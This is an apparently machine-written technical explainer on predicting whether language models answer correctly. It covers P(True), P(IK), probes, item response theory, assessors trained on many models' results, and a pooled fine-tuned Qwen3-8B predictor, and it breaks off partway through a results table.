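# Correctness predictors trained across many language models

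## What does a correctness predictor predict, and from what?

A correctness predictor estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a question is right. The model that answers is the target model. The predictor can be that same model, a different language model, or a small statistical classifier. Developers can use good estimates to withhold answers that are probably wrong or to pass questions to a stronger model. Comparing predictors can also help show researchers whether a model has some form of access to itself, which it would have if it could predict its own correctness better than any outsider with the same evidence.

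*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) expresses the task as a conditional probability, P(correct | inputs), where "correct" means that a grader marked the response correct. In the main experiments, the target models write free-form responses to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Another language model with access to the answer key marks each response right or wrong. The predictor is trained to predict those marks, so it also learns from any grading errors.

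An answer history is a record of the questions a model was asked, its answers, and their marks. A single-model predictor trains on the history of one target model, while a pooled predictor, which Xiao and colleagues call a Generalized Correctness Model, trains on the histories of several.

### The inputs

A correctness predictor estimates P(correct | inputs), and much depends on which inputs it receives. Xiao and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, the predictor receives only the question and must estimate whether the target model will answer it correctly. (An external model that does this from features of the question is also called an assessor.) In the second, it also receives the final answer, which for MMLU is a single letter. In the third, it receives the full response as well, including the reasoning and wording. The MMLU responses averaged 198 tokens, or word pieces, and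 responses to mathematics questions often exceeded 1,000.

Each extra input gives the predictor another way to predict well. With the question alone, it has to rely on the type of question and how models have done on similar ones. If it also sees the final answer, a predictor with enough knowledge to solve the question can compare its own answer with the one given, which requires no knowledge of the target model. The full response adds phrasing, such as the hedge in "I believe the answer is 4", which is lost if the predictor sees only "4".

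A high score in the two wider settings may therefore only mean that the predictor is good at answering the questions itself. Question-only prediction prevents that shortcut, so it better measures what a predictor has learned about the target. The measure is still imperfect, because a predictor can use its own difficulty with a question to predict that the target will have difficulty too.

### Asking the model about itself

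Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two of the standard ways to estimate correctness, P(True) and P(IK), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is right. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question with that answer labelled as a proposal, and asks whether the proposal is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next output. In a variant, the prompt also lists several other answers the model produced for the same question, which helped noticeably when answers were short and less when they were long. Xiao and colleagues use the name P(True) for a slightly different wording, in which the model replies "yes" or "no" and P(True) is the probability of "yes".

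P(True) is essentially a question about the world. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. The same prompt would therefore make just as much sense if given to a different model.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimated chance of getting a question right, made before any particular answer is given. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times with some randomness in the sampling. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which is equivalent to a target of two thirds. They added a small extra output, called a value head, and trained it together with the whole model. At test time they read the prediction at the last token of the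 question.

The resulting estimate changes with the information in the model's context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a P(IK) of 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%.

Although P(IK) appears to concern the model rather than the world, Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that the model may have learned to predict how hard a question is in general, not whether it knows the answer itself. This problem recurs in all later work on the subject. Either kind of prediction would produce low values on obscure trivia and high values on easy sums. Kadavath and colleagues tried to distinguish them by comparing two models trained on different data.

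A third approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, instead of its outputs. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses logistic regression on the activations at the question's last token, sampled at every fifth layer. A probe has inside access only when the activations come from the target model. If they come from a different model given the same question, the probe is an outside predictor, because anyone can run a public question through their own model.

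### Ability and difficulty

Most of what an outsider can learn comes from answer histories. The table below shows an invented example with three models and five questions.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | right | wrong | 4 |
| Model B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| Model C | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |
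| Models right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The bottom row gives a crude measure of how hard each question is. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty as the share of a reference population of models that gets a question wrong. Here that is one third for Q1 to Q3 and two thirds for Q4 and Q5. The figure depends on which models are in the population: removing model C lowers the difficulty of Q1 to Q3 to zero and raises that of Q5 to one. When Bao and colleagues compare a model's behaviour with difficulty, they compute difficulty from the other models only, so that the model's own mistakes don't affect the measure.

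Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for tests taken by people, does the same job more carefully by estimating the strength of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, is

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability of model − difficulty of question)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%.

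Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. The formula depends only on the differences between them, so the choice of zero point is arbitrary. With zero set midway between the easier and the harder questions, the table above gives these values.

| | Ability | Chance on Q1–Q3 (difficulty −1.0) | Chance on Q4–Q5 (difficulty 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
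| Model A | 1.5 | 92% | 62% |
| Model B | 0.3 | 79% | 33% |
| Model C | −1.9 | 29% | 5% |

For example, model A's chance of answering Q4 correctly is sigmoid(1.5 − 1.0) = sigmoid(0.5), or 62%. The chances also add up to the totals in the history. Model A's expected number of right answers is 3 × 0.92 + 2 × 0.62 = 4.0, and it got 4 right.

Three models are far too few for a serious estimate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even calibration from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibration from the large samples common in human testing. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected results from a public leaderboard, including those of 4,359 models on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted the one-parameter formula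 to each of six datasets, sorted the questions into ten bins by estimated difficulty, and tested models of the Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the fit. The accuracy of these models fell from bin to bin as difficulty rose. Questions that are difficult for some models are evidently, to a fair degree, difficult for others too, including models nobody has measured yet.

It is less clear that the same questions are hard for language models and people. Kordi and colleagues found mostly weak correlations, some of them negative, between their difficulty estimates and measures such as school grade or answer length. Bao and colleagues found moderate rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54, using eight models and two sets of competition mathematics problems. Their difficulty labels were derived from human performance, and the correlations may have been stronger because these human data were better.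 Either way, other language models give an outsider the best evidence of what is hard for a language model.

The formula ranks questions from easiest to hardest in the same order for every target model. Each target's ability is constant across questions, so its predicted chances differ only because the questions differ in difficulty. In the table, models A and C have very different chances, but both have higher chances on Q1 to Q3 than on Q4 and Q5. A different ability estimate would raise or lower all of a model's predicted chances without changing their order. A predictor must therefore depart from the formula to reflect anything about a particular model beyond its general ability.

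### Departures, and what counts as self-knowledge

Model C is one such exception. It failed all three easier questions but answered Q5 correctly, though the formula gave it a 5% chance of doing so.

One right answer on a hard multiple-choice question is weak evidence, because the model may have guessed. The three-parameter version of the theory accounts for lucky guesses by giving each question a minimum chance of success, c. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the formula as P = c + (1 − c) × sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty)). If Q5 has four options and a guesser gets it right a quarter of the time, c is 0.25. With a = 1 as before, model C's chance of answering Q5 correctly rises from 5% to 29%.

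The other new term, a, is the question's discrimination, which governs how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. When discrimination varies between questions, their ranking can depend on the model's ability. Take one question with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, and another with difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and ignore guessing. A model of ability 1.5 has an 88% chance of answering the first correctly and a 68% chance on the second. For a model of ability −1, the chances are 5% and 38%, so the order is reversed. Strictly, then, only the one-parameter formula guarantees the same ranking for every target. Two models can differ in which questions they are more likely to get wrong merely because one is stronger, even if neither has special knowledge.

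Other departures from the one-parameter formula are systematic. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers. The one-parameter formula would give both models nearly the same chance of success on every question, but OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on logical deduction with three objects. To capture such patterns, Luo and colleagues extend the formula by placing models and questions on a common map and subtracting the distance between them, so a model has a better chance on questions near it.

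Some systematic departures don't come from differences in knowledge or skill. In the same paper, two variants of a smaller model scored almost equally on a task about humorous edits to names. One was more accurate than the other by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, but less accurate by about 35 points when it was C. At least part of such a gap may come from a preference for certain letters, or from how the benchmark scores the options.

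These patterns are all public. Anyone with enough of Smaug's marked answers can learn that it is good at deduction puzzles, without access to the model. Self-knowledge therefore requires departures from what a model's overall ability and a question's difficulty would predict, but such departures are far from sufficient to show it.

Self-knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that is available to that model but not to an outside observer. Ashuach and colleagues call this "privileged knowledge" and describe a model's activations as having two components. The public component contains features of the question, such as its subject or the people it mentions, which any model that reads the question can pick up. The private component contains information available only to that model, such as whether its attempt to retrieve a fact from memory has succeeded. Private information counts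 as self-knowledge only to the extent that it predicts whether the answer will be right.

Suppose two questions about minor composers are alike in subject, style and general difficulty, but the target model's training data contained the answer to only one of them. A predictor can't distinguish the two using the model's record on other music questions, but it might be able to using the model's activations. If a predictor that reads the activations orders such pairs correctly more often than outside predictors can, that is evidence of self-knowledge. It isn't proof, because someone may still build an outside predictor that does as well.

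### Scoring a predictor

The usual scores for a correctness predictor measure different things and can disagree badly. Suppose three predictors each assess the same ten answers from one target model, seven of which are right.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
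| Flat predictor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good ranker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bad ranker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Accuracy counts a prediction above one half as "correct" and measures how often this matches the mark. All three predictors stay above one half throughout, so each has an accuracy of 70%. This is also the base rate, the share of questions the target model gets right. A predictor that has learned nothing can reach the base rate by predicting "correct" every time, so it can score well whenever the target model is strong.

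Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. It groups predictions of similar value and averages the gap between probability and frequency across the groups. The flat predictor says 0.7, and 70% of the answers are right, so its ECE is zero. The good ranker gives 0.8 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.6 to five others, two of them right. The gap is 0.2 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.2. The bad ranker's ECE is 0.4. Real data needs more groups, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten, with the same number of predictions in each.

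AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The good ranker orders 15 pairs correctly and ties on 6, which gives 18 out of 21, or 0.86. The bad ranker orders none correctly and also ties on 6, which gives 3 out of 21, or 0.14. The flat predictor ties on every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance.

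The flat predictor is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between answers. The good ranker is less well calibrated, but this is easy to fix. Replacing its 0.8 scores with 1.0 and its 0.6 scores with 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero and raises the accuracy to 80%, and the AUROC doesn't change because the order of the scores stays the same. Relabelling can't help the flat predictor distinguish between answers, because they would all still share one score.

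Real results can show the same pattern. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. When Xiao and colleagues used the model's own P(True) as the predictor, accuracy was 79.8%, 1.5 points above the base rate, and the AUROC was only 0.584. Their pooled predictor had an accuracy of 82.2% on the same model, 2.4 points higher than P(True), and an AUROC of 0.849.

AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks answers by their chance of being correct. Under the one-parameter ability-and-difficulty formula, changing the ability estimate for a single target doesn't change that ranking, so a better estimate can improve accuracy and calibration but not AUROC. If a test mixes answers from several targets, a predictor can score above chance just from differences in the models' overall ability, so claims about self-knowledge are best tested one target at a time.

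This raises two questions. The first is what a predictor gains from pooling many models' histories. If difficulty is largely common to all models, the histories of other models should be nearly as useful as the target's own, and there are many more of them to learn from. The second is whether access to the target's own judgement or activations still improves the ranking of its answers once a good pooled predictor has accounted for each question's difficulty and the strengths and weaknesses in the target's record.

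## Can success be predicted from the question alone, using other models' results?

An assessor is a correctness predictor that uses only the question and past scores from the target model, other models, or both. Assessors therefore show how much of a model's success an outsider can predict from the question's difficulty and the model's known strengths. They do fairly well on questions like those in their training data and much worse on unfamiliar kinds.

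### How an assessor works

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, who proposed training a second model on a system's test results. The results must come from questions that were not in the system's training data, because success on memorised questions is weak evidence of success on new ones.

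To build an assessor, researchers take only the questions and marks from the target's answer history. They convert each question into a list of numbers, often an embedding, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then fit a classifier that turns the numbers into a probability of a correct answer, adjusting it until the probabilities match the marks as closely as possible. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid to the total. For a new question, the classifier needs only those numbers, not the target's answer or activations, so researchers don't need to run the target again.

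Predicting success from the question alone avoids running a large model on questions it would get wrong. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) add that the target model could manipulate a predictor that reads its answers, much as persuasive wrong answers can fool human raters. Their rules forbid any use of the target's output but allow activations from its reading of the question, though none of the assessors they tested used these.

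Early results were promising. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that in 2022 Lexin Zhou and four co-authors trained a small model to predict the failures of much larger ones, and it could reject almost half of those failures before the larger model ran. According to *PredictaBoard*, assessors that Schellaert and colleagues (2024) built for more than 100 tasks outperformed the target models' own confidence. This is only weak evidence against self-knowledge, because a model's confidence may be a poor guide to what its activations contain.

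### Describing a new model by 100 answers

An assessor for a single model needs many graded answers from that model. Developers who switch to a new version have to collect them again, and providers such as OpenAI regularly retire old versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore built a pooled predictor, called a generic assessor, that learns mostly from earlier models' results and needs only about 100 graded answers from a new model.

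A pooled predictor needs some description of the model whose success it is predicting. Size and training data are obvious candidates, but companies often keep them secret. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describe each model by its results on a small set of reference questions:

1. Collect the marks of many models on a large set of training questions.
2. Choose about 100 of these as reference questions. Each model's description is its list of marks on them, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
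3. For every pairing of a training model with a training question, join the model's description to the question's features.
4. Train one classifier on all the pairings to predict the mark.
5. Give a new model the reference questions only, mark its answers, and join the resulting description to the features of any question of interest.

Predicting success from the question alone requires neither the right answer nor earlier models' results on that question. Standard item response theory can't do this because it estimates a question's difficulty from the scores of models that have already answered it.

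Pacchiardi and colleagues tried two kinds of question features: the question's embedding and its similarity to the embedding of each reference question. Plain logistic regression adds a total from the model's marks on the reference questions to a total from the new question's features. This has the same form as sigmoid(ability − difficulty), so it ranks questions in the same order for every target model. To reflect a model's particular strengths, the classifier must let the marks and features interact, for instance by multiplying each mark by the similarity between its reference question and the new one.

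An invented example has two reference questions, one on music and one on arithmetic. Model A gets only the music question right, and model B only the arithmetic question. A new question about a composer has a similarity of 0.9 to the music question and 0.1 to the arithmetic question. Multiplying each model's marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) by these similarities and adding the results gives a total of 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B. If the classifier has learned the formula sigmoid(4 × total − 2), the predicted chances of success are 83% for model A and 17% for model B. For a new arithmetic question with the similarities reversed, the chances are reversed.

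Pacchiardi and colleagues tried logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees and can find interactions without being told where to look. For each of nine tests, they chose the setup that did best on models and questions set aside for that choice. All nine winning setups could represent interactions. This hints that representing models' individual strengths helped, but XGBoost may have won for other reasons, such as being able to fit curved relationships.

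They also compared ways of choosing the reference questions. They described each question by its embedding, by the training models' marks on it, or by ten numbers from an item response model. For each description, they either grouped the questions into clusters and took the question nearest each cluster's centre, or used factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions and took the questions most strongly associated with each. They compared these six methods with a random set and with the best of 20 random sets. None was consistently better than a random set. Performance levelled off at about 100 questions.

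Pacchiardi and colleagues ran their experiments on two collections of questions. To make the test demanding, they chose test models that differed as much as possible from the training models.

| | HELM-Lite | KindsOfReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,285 from 6 datasets | 37,529 from 22 datasets |
| Training models | 18, from several companies | 8, all from OpenAI |
| Models for choosing the setup | 4 | 2 |
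| Test models | 8, all from Anthropic or Meta | 4, all versions of GPT-4 |
| Subjects held out in turn | mathematics; law; common sense, medicine and general knowledge | arithmetic; causal reasoning; seven other kinds of reasoning; world knowledge and common sense |

They compared the generic assessor with three others. The single-model assessor was trained on the test model's own marks on all the training questions (2,400 in HELM-Lite and 21,016 in KindsOfReasoning). The "reference only" assessor used only the test model's marks on the reference questions. The "all train data" assessor treated the training models as one model and ignored the test model's marks.

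When the new questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, the single-model assessor always had a higher AUROC than the generic assessor, but usually only slightly. So about 100 marks from the target, combined with other models' results, were nearly as useful as thousands of marks from the target. The generic assessor almost always equalled or beat the reference-only and all-train-data assessors.

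The comparison with the all-train-data assessor is the most informative about self-knowledge. That assessor estimates only shared difficulty, since it gives a question the same score for every target model. If the generic assessor beats it, information about the target must have helped. But the generic assessor won some comparisons and nearly tied others, so in some cases shared difficulty alone did about as well.

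The assessors generally performed worse when the test covered a subject missing from the training data. In four of the seven such tests, the reference-only assessor, the all-train-data assessor or both beat the generic assessor, which had probably learned patterns specific to its training questions. In some tests even the single-model assessor did badly. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered two explanations: embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard, or the language models of the time may have been inherently unpredictable on unfamiliar material. Work published the next year suggests that the embeddings were at least part of the problem.

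### PredictaBoard

*PredictaBoard* returned to training a separate assessor for each target and left assessors that cover several targets to later work. It provides the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro. For each model, it combined four ways of turning questions into numbers with three classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of target and assessor. Most pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors did no better.

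The benchmark measures the share of questions a user can let the target answer while keeping errors below a chosen limit. It doesn't rank pairs by prediction alone, because a model that fails every question is perfectly predictable but useless. In the earlier example of ten answers, the good ranker gives its higher score to five answers, all correct. With a 20% error limit, a user can accept those five, so the share is 50%. The flat predictor can't separate the answers, and accepting all ten would mean 30% errors, so its share is zero.

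On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs did well at a limit of 20%, partly because the best target answered 75% of the questions correctly. The share of acceptable questions fell drastically at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at limits stricter than 5%. When assessors trained on MMLU-Pro were tested on BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were even lower and different pairs performed best. Doing well on MMLU-Pro therefore did not make an assessor a safe choice for unfamiliar questions.

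### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced embeddings with human-readable ratings. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to "5 or above", for the demands a question makes. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how much time a question takes, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely it is that the target's training data included something similar. A puzzle about what one person wrongly believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, reflects how hard it is to get the answer right by luck.

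GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed with the consensus of human raters at an average of 0.86, on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. For each of 15 target models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the model's success from the 19 numbers.

They compared this demand-based assessor with a random forest given the average of the question's GloVe embeddings, an older, word-by-word kind of embedding, and with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the text of the questions. They also trained a pooled version of the demand-based assessor on all 15 targets, with an added label to identify the target. The table shows AUROC, with ECE in brackets, averaged over the targets with more weight on the more accurate ones.

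| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, one target | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Demand ratings, pooled | 0.838 (0.020) | 0.812 (0.029) | 0.735 (0.049) |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, even GloVe embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.805, far above most results in PredictaBoard. The most likely reason is that the questions mix law exams, molecule design and olympiad mathematics, so an assessor can score well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. This helps much less on MMLU-Pro alone. The GloVe assessor's drop to 0.480 on new benchmarks fits this explanation, since recognising familiar benchmarks is no use there.

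For GPT-4o, the GloVe assessor's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.398, well below chance. Part of this drop may be an artefact of the test. Holding out a benchmark on which the target model does badly raises the model's average score in the remaining data, which raises the predictions for the questions it tends to fail. If the AUROC is calculated over all the held-out benchmarks together, this effect can push it below 0.5.

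The demand-based assessor kept more of its performance on new benchmarks, scoring 0.747. Its probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies than those of the GloVe and Llama assessors in all three settings. The questions and targets differ from those of the 2024 experiments, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the unpredictability in the 2024 experiments evidently came from poor descriptions of the questions.

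The drop in AUROC from new tasks to new benchmarks was largest for models trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the assessor with too few failures to learn from. Stronger models released since would fail even fewer of these questions, so the same set would be less informative about them.

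In a further experiment, the assessor still had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks when its only inputs were atypicality, volume and unguessability. Much of its success therefore came from how common, long or guessable the questions were. These properties would affect most targets in a similar way, which is a reason to interpret the high scores cautiously.

Pooling the 15 targets made almost no difference to AUROC and slightly worsened calibration, although the pooled assessor had 15 times as much data. Each target already had thousands of marks, so there may have been little left to learn from other models. The label provides no information about a model outside the training set, but a list of that model's marks on reference questions does. In these experiments, pooling helped mainly by reducing the number of marks a new model needs.

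GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the targets, so its ratings might have reflected its own weaknesses. If they did, the demand ratings should have had an unusually large advantage over the fine-tuned Llama when GPT-4o was the target. There is no sign of this on familiar tasks, where the advantage in AUROC was 0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.006 for the largest Llama target. This evidence is only indirect, because GPT-4o was rating the questions, not predicting its own success.

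### What an assessor can know about one model

An assessor that has a profile of a target's strengths can use more than the target's overall ability to predict success. Zhou and colleagues do this with a formula that needs no trained classifier. For each demand, they estimate the target's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They then calculate sigmoid(ability − demand) for each of the 18 ability-demand pairs, add a number for guessability, and average the results.

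The predicted chance of success depends on how the chances for each ability are averaged. If a model has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question has demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, ignoring guessing. The model exceeds three of the demands but falls far short of the second. An ordinary average gives 67%, while a geometric mean, which penalises a single low value more heavily, gives 52%. Zhou and colleagues got the best AUROCs overall from an average between these two. For GPT-4o it reached 0.826, against 0.882 for the random forest on familiar tasks. The forest could also learn which demands matter most, so its advantage need not reflect anything peculiar to GPT-4o.

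Outsiders can measure how these profiles differ between models. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason at length improved its logic and mathematics.

Other researchers learn the profile from a model's right and wrong answers instead of defining its dimensions in advance. *JE-IRT* (2025) represents each model as a list of numbers learned only from those answers. It argues for this partly on the grounds that a single order of questions from easy to hard fits the results badly. *JE-IRT* fitted the two-parameter version of item response theory to a large set of model results and found that many questions had a discrimination near zero or negative. A negative value means that stronger models were less likely to answer the question correctly. Such questions may draw on unusual skills, but some may have wrong answer keys.

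*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) also combines several abilities per model with information about the question to predict results on questions no model has tried. It names Truong and colleagues (2025) as its closest predecessor. They combined the one-parameter formula with question embeddings to estimate a new question's difficulty from its text.

A learned profile may not accurately describe a model's abilities. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that the weights in a logistic regression depend on the mix of tasks in the tests. A model that seems weak at law may have done badly only on the kind of legal question that was common in the data.

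The amount of evidence about the target model also limits prediction. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' generic assessor, two models with the same marks on the reference questions get the same prediction for every other question, however different they are. A hundred marks are enough to estimate overall ability fairly well. If a model gets 70% of such questions right, the typical sampling error is about 5 percentage points. But if the questions are spread evenly over 22 datasets, each dataset has only four or five, and the typical error for a single dataset is about 20 points, so the marks can reliably show only coarse strengths and weaknesses.

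The single-model assessor had thousands of graded answers from which it could have learned a much more detailed profile, yet its advantage was small. Either the extra detail adds little, or the embeddings were too crude for the assessor to learn it. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and a better outside predictor would be possible only under the second.

Even with better features, a predictor would miss some differences between questions. In the earlier pair of questions about minor composers, the target's training data contained the answer to only one, but both questions would probably have the same demand ratings and nearly the same embeddings. Atypicality ratings don't solve the problem, because they reflect how common a question seems in general, not what a particular model was trained on and retained.

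But the gap between an assessor's score and a perfect score doesn't measure the target's self-knowledge, because part of the gap has other causes. Zhou and colleagues list several, including lucky guesses, randomness in the target's output, and errors in grading and rating. Such chance effects limit every predictor, including the target itself. For example, if a target has an 80% chance of success on half the questions and a 60% chance on the other half, a predictor that outputs these exact chances has an AUROC of only 0.62.

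## How is one predictor trained on many models' answers, and how accurate is it?

The pooled predictor that Xiao and colleagues built is a language model, Qwen3-8B. Unlike assessors, which use only the question, it also uses the target model's response. Human forecasters improve by tracking how their predictions turn out, but a language model normally has no such history to learn from, so Xiao and colleagues supplied one.

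One copy of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on the answer histories of eight models, and other copies were each fine-tuned on the history of a single model. The copy trained on all eight predicted correctness more accurately than the single-model copies for nearly every model, by about two percentage points on average. It was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for every model.

### Collecting the answer histories

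The pool contains Qwen2.5 in four sizes (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters), Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B. Each model answered questions from MMLU and from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions without answer options. The models answered both sets in free form, and a judge model marked the responses using the reference answers. The TriviaQA responses averaged about 70 tokens, roughly a third the length of the MMLU responses.

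For each model and dataset, Xiao and colleagues used 70% of the marked answers (about 10,000) for training and 25% (about 3,500) for testing. They set aside the remaining 5% to adjust a trained predictor's probabilities.

The test questions are the same for every model, so neither the pooled predictor nor a predictor trained on one model's history has seen any model's marked answers to them. Otherwise the pooled predictor would have an unfair advantage. Suppose a question appeared in the training data with Llama3.1-8B's answer and in the test data with Gemma's. The pooled predictor could memorise from Llama's marked answer that option C is right, and then just check whether Gemma chose C. A predictor trained only on Gemma's history would never have seen the question.

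The pooled training set combines the eight histories and contains about 80,000 marked answers. Xiao and colleagues trained one pooled predictor on MMLU and another on TriviaQA. A pooled predictor takes about as much computation to train as all eight single-model predictors together, but it learns from eight times as many marked answers as any one of them. The extra data consists only of more models' answers to the same questions.

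### From "yes" or "no" to a probability

Each marked answer becomes a prompt for Qwen3-8B. The prompt names the target model, describes the task as grading that model's responses, and gives the question and the full response. It then asks for "yes" if the response is correct and "no" otherwise. During training, the word that matches the mark follows the prompt. At test time, the prediction is the probability that Qwen3-8B assigns to "yes". This is the P(True) measurement, taken after fine-tuning.

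Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. The weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The correction to each matrix is the product of two much thinner ones, and training changes only the thin ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, while its two thin matrices have about 262,000 together at rank 32, the setting used here. Xiao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, which help govern how the model combines information from different parts of a text.

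Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the cross-entropy loss. If the predictor gives "yes" probability p, the loss is −log(p) when the mark is "right" and −log(1 − p) when it is "wrong". Only the final "yes" or "no" counts towards the loss, so the predictor doesn't learn to imitate the target's responses.

This loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability matches the true frequency of right answers. Suppose 70% of the answers in some group are right and the predictor can't tell which ones. With natural logarithms, predicting 0.7 for every answer gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.69 and predicting 0.9 gives 0.76.

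Models trained with this loss can still be badly calibrated on new data, and some researchers have proposed replacing it. Xiao and colleagues found that a suitable batch size was enough for good calibration. The batch size is the number of examples processed before each weight update. The table shows their results for a single-model predictor of Qwen2.5-7B and the approximate number of updates in one pass through 10,000 examples.

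| Batch size | Updates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 81.0% | 0.146 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 80.3% | 0.118 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 79.8% | 0.066 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 79.5% | 0.028 |
| 16 | 625 | 79.2% | 0.025 |
| 32 | 313 | 78.8% | 0.030 |
| 64 | 156 | 78.0% | 0.039 |
| 128 | 78 | 75.0% | 0.102 |

In the table, accuracy falls steadily as the batch size grows, but calibration is best at middle batch sizes and worst at the smallest, where accuracy is highest. Xiao and colleagues chose a batch size of 16 for both kinds of predictor, which in this case lowered accuracy by nearly two points but made the probabilities much better calibrated.

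The cause may be the number of updates rather than batch size itself, since a larger batch also means fewer updates and the experiment changed both at once. With only 78 updates, the predictor may have stayed close to the poorly calibrated model it started from. With 10,000, it may have become too confident about patterns in its training data.

### Pooled against single-model predictors

The table shows the results for all eight targets. The first figure in each cell is for the single-model predictor, and the second is for the pooled one.

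| Target | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.0% → 82.0% | 0.864 → 0.894 | 83.2% → 87.2% | 0.912 → 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% → 81.6% | 0.848 → 0.878 | 81.6% → 85.0% | 0.888 → 0.924 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% → 83.4% | 0.835 → 0.867 | 81.8% → 86.0% | 0.888 → 0.928 |
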